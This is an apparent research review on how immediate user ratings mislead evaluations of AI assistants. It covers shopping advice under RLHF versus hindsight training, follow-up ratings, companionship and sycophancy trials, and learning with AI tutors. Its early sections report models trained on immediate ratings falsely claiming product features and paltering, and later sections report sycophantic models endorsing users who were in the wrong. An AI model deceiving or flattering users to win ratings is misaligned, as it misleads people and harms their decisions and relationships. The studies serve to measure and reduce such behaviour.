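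The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping alone also had some effect on other tests. The average score on a set of tests for hallucination (fluent but false output) was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. A measure of how much a model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences changed very little, rising from 0.685 to 0.700 with RLHF and falling to 0.667 with RLHS.

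*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. The team took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions, in which the assistant knew that the product had the requested feature, knew that it did not, or had no information. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information and 11.8% of those where the feature was absent. After RLHF, these figures were 84.5% and 67.9%.

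After RLHF, the model's claims diverged from its internal beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The model did not seem to have become confused about the products, and this divergence is what we would expect if training had rewarded optimistic forecasts. The researchers also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the customer's utility. The loss from paltering, or using true statements to mislead, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 points after RLHF, while the loss from unsupported claims barely changed. Paltering is hard to catch by checking an assistant's sentences one at a time, since each may be accurate. A rating based on how the purchase turned out can catch it if the outcome reveals what the assistant left out.

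These tests reused the RLHF models from the original shopping experiments, so they explain the earlier result better than they replicate it.

### Two ratings from 200 people

Liang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with human participants. Both were trained with DPO, the RLHF assistant on immediate ratings and the RLHS assistant with partial hindsight. The researchers recruited 200 people in the US through the research platform Prolific and chose ten shopping scenarios at random. In each scenario, ten people used the RLHF assistant and ten used the RLHS assistant.

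Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of items with hidden features. They could ask the assistant about the feature or the price, or make their decision. The assistant's answers had been generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

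| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are effectively tied. They differ by 0.05, and with about 100 people in each group and the reported spread, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.14. After the outcome, the RLHF assistant fell more than a point behind. The immediate ratings in this study therefore didn't show which assistant was better, whereas in the simulations they were clearly higher for the worse assistant.

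RLHS assistant users who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but there was no detectable relationship among RLHF assistant users. This suggests that immediate ratings can be informative when the assistant is honest. However, an evaluator who has only the ratings cannot tell whether the assistant was honest.

The purchase and its outcome were only minutes apart, as participants took a median of 4 minutes and 54 seconds to complete the whole session. Before the second rating, they learned only whether the item had one feature, though Liang and colleagues call that rating a measure of long-term satisfaction. Someone who owns an 8K television for a year may discover that the remote is frustrating or that they hardly watch anything in 8K, which the study could not have revealed. The participants also had no money at stake and had not chosen the requirement themselves.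 The study is good evidence that people lower their rating when they learn that an assistant misled them about something they had been told to care about, but it does not measure how real customers feel after months of ownership.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The raters in training were language models, so it matters how closely they resemble people. Liang and colleagues checked this in a separate study of ten scenarios, each with 30 participants who shopped at two stores and said which they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's with 95% accuracy. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, ten matches in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Comparing the simulated customer with the majority also hides how much the 30 participants in each scenario disagreed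 with each other.

Simulation is harder in a real store. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents that imitated each person. The agents were good at predicting whether someone would buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. (F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were correct with the share of real purchases that the agents predicted.) But the agents chose the same product as the person they imitated only about 2% of the time, and they tended to rate their satisfaction more conservatively than people did.

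Exact matches are rare in a store as large as Amazon, and two people with the same needs might buy different products. Still, RLHS has to simulate a particular decision before it can simulate the consequences. Simulating the decision is fairly easy with three options and one firm requirement, but much harder when a customer has vague preferences and thousands of products to choose from.

The final version of the paper (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) covers the same three kinds of advice. Another limitation is that both assistants the researchers trained were small by 2025 standards and are far behind current systems. A stronger model could simulate outcomes more accurately, but it could also be better at finding facts that a partial outcome leaves hidden, as with the dishwasher. The published experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

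### Linking advice to real purchases

Measuring real outcomes would avoid the problems of simulation, but stores and AI companies each see only part of what happens. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work at the company Scrunch AI, followed a panel of consumers from an assistant's answer to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. The panelists had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

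The advice clearly influenced which pages shoppers visited. After an answer that named a specific product, 2.07% of shoppers who had not recently been to the store visited that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. But 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign of having come from an assistant, and 54% followed a web search. Of the searches made shortly before a first visit to a store, 28% named the recommended product, and the store recorded those visits as ordinary search traffic. So a retailer that wanted to send its returns data to the developer would usually not know which sales to include.

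Iannelli and Ai propose evaluating shopping assistants by the share of answers that lead to a visit to the named product. This measure comes later than a thumbs-up and records what people do, but it would not expose the assistant that lied about option B, because a false claim of 8K at $1,010 would probably send more people to the product's page. The researchers did not observe purchases, which they note would require order data from the stores. Even an order shows only that the customer believed the advice. Returns, complaints and later ratings would reveal more about whether the advice was good.

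### BITE and the second question

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a Chrome extension that asks users for a rating after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and again when something related seems to have happened.

BITE first uses a language model to sort each conversation into one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework, or to set it aside. If the topic is on the list, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. The extension then watches for related messages that the user opens in Gmail. When an email falls under the same topic, BITE compares its words with those of the earlier conversation:

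similarity = number of distinct words in both texts / number of distinct words in either text.

A score above 0.5 triggers the second question. Someone who asked ChatGPT about holiday destinations, for example, might see it when a booking confirmation arrives. BITE shows the user the original exchange, asks whether it influenced their decision and invites them to rate it again. It also asks permission to share the browsing history between the two moments, which stays on the user's computer until then.

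This rule is simple enough to run in a browser, but it misses many relevant emails. If a conversation contains 300 distinct words and a hotel confirmation contains 100, the similarity cannot exceed 100 / 300 = 0.33, even if every word of the email appeared in the conversation. Long conversations followed by short confirmations will never trigger a follow-up. A match also doesn't prove that the user followed the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat the email only as a good occasion to ask.

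Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Homework accounted for 69% of the recorded conversations and shopping for just under 10%. The table shows how the ratings changed on a five-point scale.

| Quality | Raised | Lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
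| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

For every quality, most of the rating changes were unfavorable to the assistant (a higher harmfulness rating is worse). Trust fell in 32 of the 71 cases and rose in eight.

Interviews suggested several reasons. Some people had tried the advice. One participant followed a recipe, had to use YouTube to understand it and found that "the meal was not as much as I expected", though this conversation was not rated through BITE. Others had checked an answer elsewhere. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Checking could also improve ratings, as when one participant raised the scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers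 for a school project.

### What eight people can show

The study shows that the method works in everyday use. People answered a second time, some of their ratings changed within two days, and they could often explain why. The recipe and the repealed policy are real examples of information that an immediate rating could not have included.

The study cannot show how common such changes are. The 71 pairs of ratings came from eight people, most of them frequent users of AI and several of them students, so one person who tended to lower scores could have a large effect. For clarity, 29 ratings fell and none rose, which would be almost impossible by chance if all the ratings were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. That would make sense if the test treated each person, rather than each rating, as one observation. Only trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with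 five independent tests there is a 23% chance that at least one would fall below it even if nothing had changed.

The downward trend may also have causes other than bad advice. A rating that starts at 5 can only stay the same or fall, so a group of generous first ratings will tend to drift down when people answer again. The questions themselves may have made people more critical. One participant said that the repeated surveys drew attention to how readily the assistant offered praise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure objective outcomes, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. (Whether a later judgement deserves more weight than an earlier one is a separate question.)

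A larger study could address several of these problems by asking a randomly chosen half of the users to rate the assistant again after a related event, and the other half after the same delay but no such event. If ratings fell equally in both groups, the event would not be the cause. For shopping, the researchers could also ask participants to share their order and return records, and check whether trust fell more when the product was not what the assistant had promised.

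## Companionship and agreeable advice followed for weeks

People who talk to an AI system about a quarrel or a lonely evening rarely get a clear, early sign of whether the conversation was good for them. Any harm may appear only as a gradual change in how they feel about the system and the people around them. Several research teams have therefore followed users in randomized trials, which assign people to different versions of an AI system by chance. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the system.

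### One conversation about a quarrel

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because the model was sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy within a single conversation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum in which readers had agreed that the user was wrong.

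The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and gave a 13% higher score for how likely they were to use it again.

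In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. After reading the model's reply, they wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

People gave the high ratings and expressed reluctance to apologize in the same survey, so a second question revealed the divergence without a later follow-up. But the survey recorded only what they intended to do, and someone who leaves a conversation feeling vindicated may still apologize the next morning.

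The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The other model disapproved of the users' actions, so the difference combines the effect of support with the effect of criticism. The researchers included no neutral model because people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologize for.

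Cheng and colleagues want developers to optimize for long-term social outcomes as well as short-term satisfaction. To do that, developers would need to know which outcomes change with repeated use, and they cannot learn that from a single conversation.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can enjoy the game less each year and still be unable to stay away. Asking users how engaging a conversation was measures liking, while their sadness when the conversations stop, or their plans to have more, is closer to wanting.

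Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the two separate when people talk to a model that behaves like a friend. To control the model's friendliness precisely, they altered its internal activity instead of giving it written instructions. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. Using thousands of paired replies, one warm and one distant, the researchers trained a list of numbers v, called a steering vector. Adding v at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. During a conversation, the layer's numbers h become

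h′ = h + λv,

where λ is the dose. The trial used five doses from −1 to +1. At 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves normally. At positive doses it seeks a relationship by joking, expressing simulated emotions, claiming experiences of its own and showing a personal interest in the user. At negative doses it is formal and keeps its distance. In simulations, a request to act differently hardly changed the steered model, whereas models that had received their manner through written instructions often gave it up. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28.

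In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 91% finished. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% answered a survey about a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within each.

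### Four weeks with a friendly model

The table compares all the positive doses with all the negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of relationship-seeking models | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell overall, faster at higher doses |
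| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose overall, faster at higher doses |
| Plans to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The friendly models lost 0.17 points of engagingness per session, while the distant ones gained 0.19. The lead in session n was therefore about

11 − 0.36(n − 1),

which gives 4.2 in session 20. If the trend continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear around session 32, in the seventh week. The trial ended before then, and habits often level off, so nobody knows whether it would. A developer who chose between the models by their ratings in the fourth week would still have picked a friendly one.

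Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, mostly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose access. When the study ended, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model rather than leave at once. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the model in only one session. But relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes than distant ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

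Despite the attachment, people's health did not improve. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on matters such as depression, anxiety and loneliness into one score for emotional health and one for social health. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores vary. The difference between people who used friendly models and those who used distant ones was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but very small average effects of friendliness over a month. They don't show that talking to AI has no effect, because both groups talked to AI.

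People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. However, this relies on the weaker comparison between studies.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose liking fell while their wanting rose, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants, but about a quarter of people would show it by chance if the two trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, one more showed it for every 11.

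It is harder to tell whether this attachment is unhealthy. People are also sad to part from good friends, and a friendship can still be worthwhile after the initial excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues respond that attachment in a healthy relationship deepens along with mutual understanding and brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood each week and had no measurable benefit. This is a reasonable case for concern, but it falls well short of showing addiction in a general population that used the model for a few minutes a day.

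### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group only answered surveys at the start and end. The researchers produced the neutral version by having a model remove validating language from each reply. They chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

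Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version continued to give higher ratings after their sessions than users of the neutral version. They felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood also grew faster than in the neutral group, although neither version remembered earlier conversations. The other ratings stayed level or declined slightly.

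Ibrahim and colleagues also asked how satisfied people were with their real-world social interactions. The average was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Time spent with other people did not differ between the groups.

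Ibrahim and colleagues favor the explanation that the assistant changed the standard by which users judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. However, the study randomized which assistant people used, but not the size of this gap, so dissatisfaction with friends could also have made the AI seem more understanding.

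The result needs replication. The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and several of their main outcomes, including intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no significant difference. The groups differed on one main outcome. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. In the AI groups, 15.7% of participants did not complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the groups. Because the study compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI, the difference in satisfaction does not show that people would have been happier with their friends if they had used no AI.

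### Why asking again helped in only one trial

Two evaluators could each repeat a question over a long period and see different trends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, an evaluator who kept asking how engaging the model was would have seen its appeal fade. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an evaluator who kept asking about the conversations would have become more confident in the sycophantic model every week.

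The difference comes from what the questions were about. Each rating was still immediate, and twenty immediate ratings are not equivalent to a hindsight rating. Users' ratings of an assistant will fall if they tire of it, but may stay the same or even rise if they become less satisfied with their friends, because the assistant looks better by comparison. An evaluator can detect this drop in satisfaction only by asking users about their friends.

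Return visits are no better a guide to benefit here than on social media. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the models that lost appeal also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so people may return because they want companionship as well as because they benefit from it.

The two trials do not show that people tire of friendliness but never of agreement. The treatments overlapped, since the steering vector that made Llama friendlier also made it much more sycophantic. The trials also differed in model, country, topics and schedule. Even on a similar measure, the feeling of being understood by the AI, scores fell over time in the British trial and rose in the American one. It is unclear which of the differences between the trials explains their different results.

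Letting users choose a version does not replace these measurements if they choose after brief use, because the choice is then also an immediate rating. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, in three short exchanges each, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

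### Advice that people followed

A system can also seem less harmful when it is evaluated later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% answered another survey two to three weeks later.

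By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% had followed at least one suggestion. People did not seem more cautious when the stakes were higher, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group on a well-being scale that combined several questionnaires. At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. An evaluator who stopped at the end of the session might have concluded that the advice was harmful. A simpler explanation is that talking about a failing relationship is less pleasant than talking about gardening, and the effect wears off. But the follow-up showed no benefit from the advice either, as well-being in both groups had returned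 to roughly where it started.

The follow-up also shows how a hindsight rating can mislead. When asked how much the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. They also showed larger gains in well-being. But people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same advantage, so these differences are weak evidence for the advice. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives, or more willing to tell researchers that it worked.

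The trial covered a single conversation, relied on participants' own reports of their actions and used a filter that blocked harmful replies. It therefore provides little evidence about heavy users or people in crisis. Averages could also hide harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues counted how many participants developed signs of depression or anxiety or got clearly worse. The rate was about 6–8% in every group, with no sign that advice raised it.

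### Assistants that know the user

Deployed AI assistants increasingly remember their users, which could strengthen attachment and make advice more influential. Luettgau and colleagues found small effects of this kind. Among people whose model had personal information about them, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose model did not, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher.

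*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, mainly examined personalization. Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. The analysis included 992 people who completed all five days. Of those who started, 9.75% dropped out.

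With each session, users felt closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19) and found it more useful (d = 0.12), but at about the same rate in all three groups. Repeated contact therefore seems to have mattered more than personalization. An evaluator who compared a personalized assistant in its fifth session with an ordinary one in its first would wrongly attribute the difference to personalization.

The first day was misleading in another way. People whose chatbot had their profile were initially less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.39 points. This gap shrank by about 0.05 points per session, so by the fifth session it was

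0.39 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.19.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just started using already has information about them, and then get used to it. But people whose chatbot relied on memory were also less receptive on the first day, when it had no memories to use. This may be partly because both chatbots had instructions to personalize their replies.

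After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. The group whose chatbot had a profile remained more comfortable asking experts than the ordinary group did. These results fit the concern that AI advice competes with human advice. But every participant used a chatbot, so five days of answering questions about difficult relationships might also have made people more reluctant to confide in others.

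### Two weeks without AI

To learn what AI use replaces, researchers need to observe people who stop using it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US and asked them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service web addresses and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from other devices. 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so these were not mainly people looking for company.

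During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for longer. This group also had more in-person contact and felt more socially supported, and the difference between the groups in daily social contact grew over time. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of AI. Emotional state, broader well-being and working time did not change significantly.

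Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Zhao and colleagues calculated this figure differently from the earlier one, so the effect did not necessarily grow. By then, the group that had gone without AI for longer also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither of these two differences had been significant at the end of the trial, so an evaluation that stopped there would have missed them.

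Users could not have reported these effects by rating their conversations. Someone who asks an AI for a recipe can get a perfect answer and rightly give it a thumbs-up, but that rating doesn't record that they would otherwise have called a parent. This loss of human contact also helps to reconcile the trial with the one by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people had the same amount of social time whether they used sycophantic or neutral AI, because both versions could have replaced some human contact equally.

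Uneven dropout weakens the evidence. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the longer-abstaining group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If those who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of abstaining would look larger than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropout in several ways and got similar results, but adjustments cannot account for unmeasured differences. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who complied for two weeks earned a bonus of $80 instead of less than $6. Among those who stayed to the end, 81% of the longer-abstaining group fully complied.

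### An app that helped students

Some longer trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The 486 participants, all students at three US colleges, received either the app or a place on a waiting list. The chatbot talks to students about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment, going for a walk or having a meaningful conversation with another person.

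Positive feelings were similar in the two groups at the start. By week 4 they were higher among students with the app (d = 0.23), and by week 6 the difference had grown (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but faster with the app, and the students who used it felt a stronger sense of belonging on campus. Mindfulness declined among students on the waiting list and held steady among those with the app. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, perhaps because most of the students were not ill to begin with.

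This is the opposite of the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues observed, and the app's design may explain it. Flourish directs students toward other people, while the relationship-seeking models encouraged users to bond with the model itself. But the trials' comparison groups also differed. Students on the waiting list received nothing new, so the app's benefit could come partly from having any new activity or from expecting the app to work. Luettgau and colleagues controlled for some of this by comparing advice with a friendly chat about hobbies, and they found no lasting advantage for the advice.

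About 28% of the students did not complete the final survey, with similar rates in both groups. The researchers had asked students with the app to use it at least two days a week, but only 43% did so throughout. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. However, researchers without such ties led recruitment and data collection at the colleges. The students still had the app when they answered the final survey, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit continues after they stop using it.

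## AI help that raises performance now and skill later measured without it

Researchers who study how AI affects learning usually take the AI away before the final test to see what people can do on their own. Someone who solves twice as many problems with a chatbot may have learned a lot or may have copied the answers, and the score doesn't show which. Experienced workers face a related risk called deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of use.

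### Three kinds of practice at a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in fall 2023 and reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They published the final version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

About fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both scores counted toward students' grades. Classes differed only in the help they had during practice:

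- **No AI:** students used their textbook and notes.
- **GPT Base:** students also had an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and would give them the answer.
- **GPT Tutor:** students had the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The table shows scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, it adds their estimated effect to the average of the classes without AI.

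| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (−1%) |

The classes without AI came last in practice but almost tied for first in the exam, while the classes with GPT Base fell from second to last. A school that chose between an ordinary chatbot and no AI based on practice scores would pick the chatbot, which left students worse prepared.

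The ranking reversed because the researchers took the chatbot away. The passage of time had little to do with it, since the exam took place at the end of the same session. If students had kept the chatbot for the exam, the GPT Base classes would probably have stayed ahead, and might have done so all year.

Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam because of it. Immediate ratings would therefore not have shown the loss.

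Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores of students who had practiced with GPT Base. The chatbot's mistakes could have misled them, or they could have copied its answers without learning the method. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Practice scores were much lower on problems it tended to get wrong, as we would expect if students copied. But its errors made little difference to their scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers estimate that GPT Base would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points even on problems it always solved correctly, about two-thirds of the overall 5.4-point drop. This supports the copying explanation, although the 3.5-point estimate is not statistically significant by itself.

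### What the hint-giving tutor shows

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast current AI with a good mentor, who puts the other person's growth above immediate results. GPT Tutor was an attempt to build something closer to a mentor. It used the same model and problems as GPT Base, but the drop in exam scores almost disappeared, so practicing with AI does not have to harm learning.

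GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the trial cannot establish which safeguard made the difference. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

But GPT Tutor didn't improve exam results either. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice as those without AI, but about the same on the exam, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from roughly 3 points worse to 2 points better. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected the tutor to beat the classes without AI. A developer who optimized a tutor for practice scores could therefore raise those scores a lot without students learning any more mathematics.

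Later work suggests that better designs can help. Hamsa Bastani and Angel Chung gave all the students in a Python course the same AI tutor and changed only the order of the practice problems. Half the students got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the others, the software used their chats and attempted solutions to determine when they were ready for harder problems, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The researchers report in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* that these students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. Everyone in the trial had the tutor, so the result does not show that the tutor was better than no AI.

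*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collected 22 estimates from 13 randomized experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that made it a coach. The average covers very different systems, so it doesn't predict the effect on a student using an ordinary chatbot at home.

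### Programmers learning a new library

People can also use the same assistant in very different ways. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

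The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. On the quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which is about 15% of the available points. The paper instead gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

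Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
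| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, close to the result without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study the code.

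### A week later and two years later

Both experiments tested people within minutes, but Contractor and Reyes waited longer. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some students were allowed to use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two-thirds of them did.

On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The students with earlier access also broke the rules more often during the test, which the researchers calculate could explain up to a third of the difference. A week later, they were still ahead by 5.1 points.

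The ranking within the AI group reversed between the two essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI. In the second session, when nobody had AI, their advantage was 0.02 SD. Students who used AI mainly for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay (0.05 SD) but were 0.22 SD ahead on the second, though that estimate is imprecise. A teacher who graded only the first essay would have rewarded students for having the AI do the work.

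These students had an ordinary chatbot, as the GPT Base classes in Turkey did, but they benefited from it. One likely reason is that they didn't stop early, as they could have at home. Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the task, since they had little else to do in the lab, and those with AI wrote less and read more.

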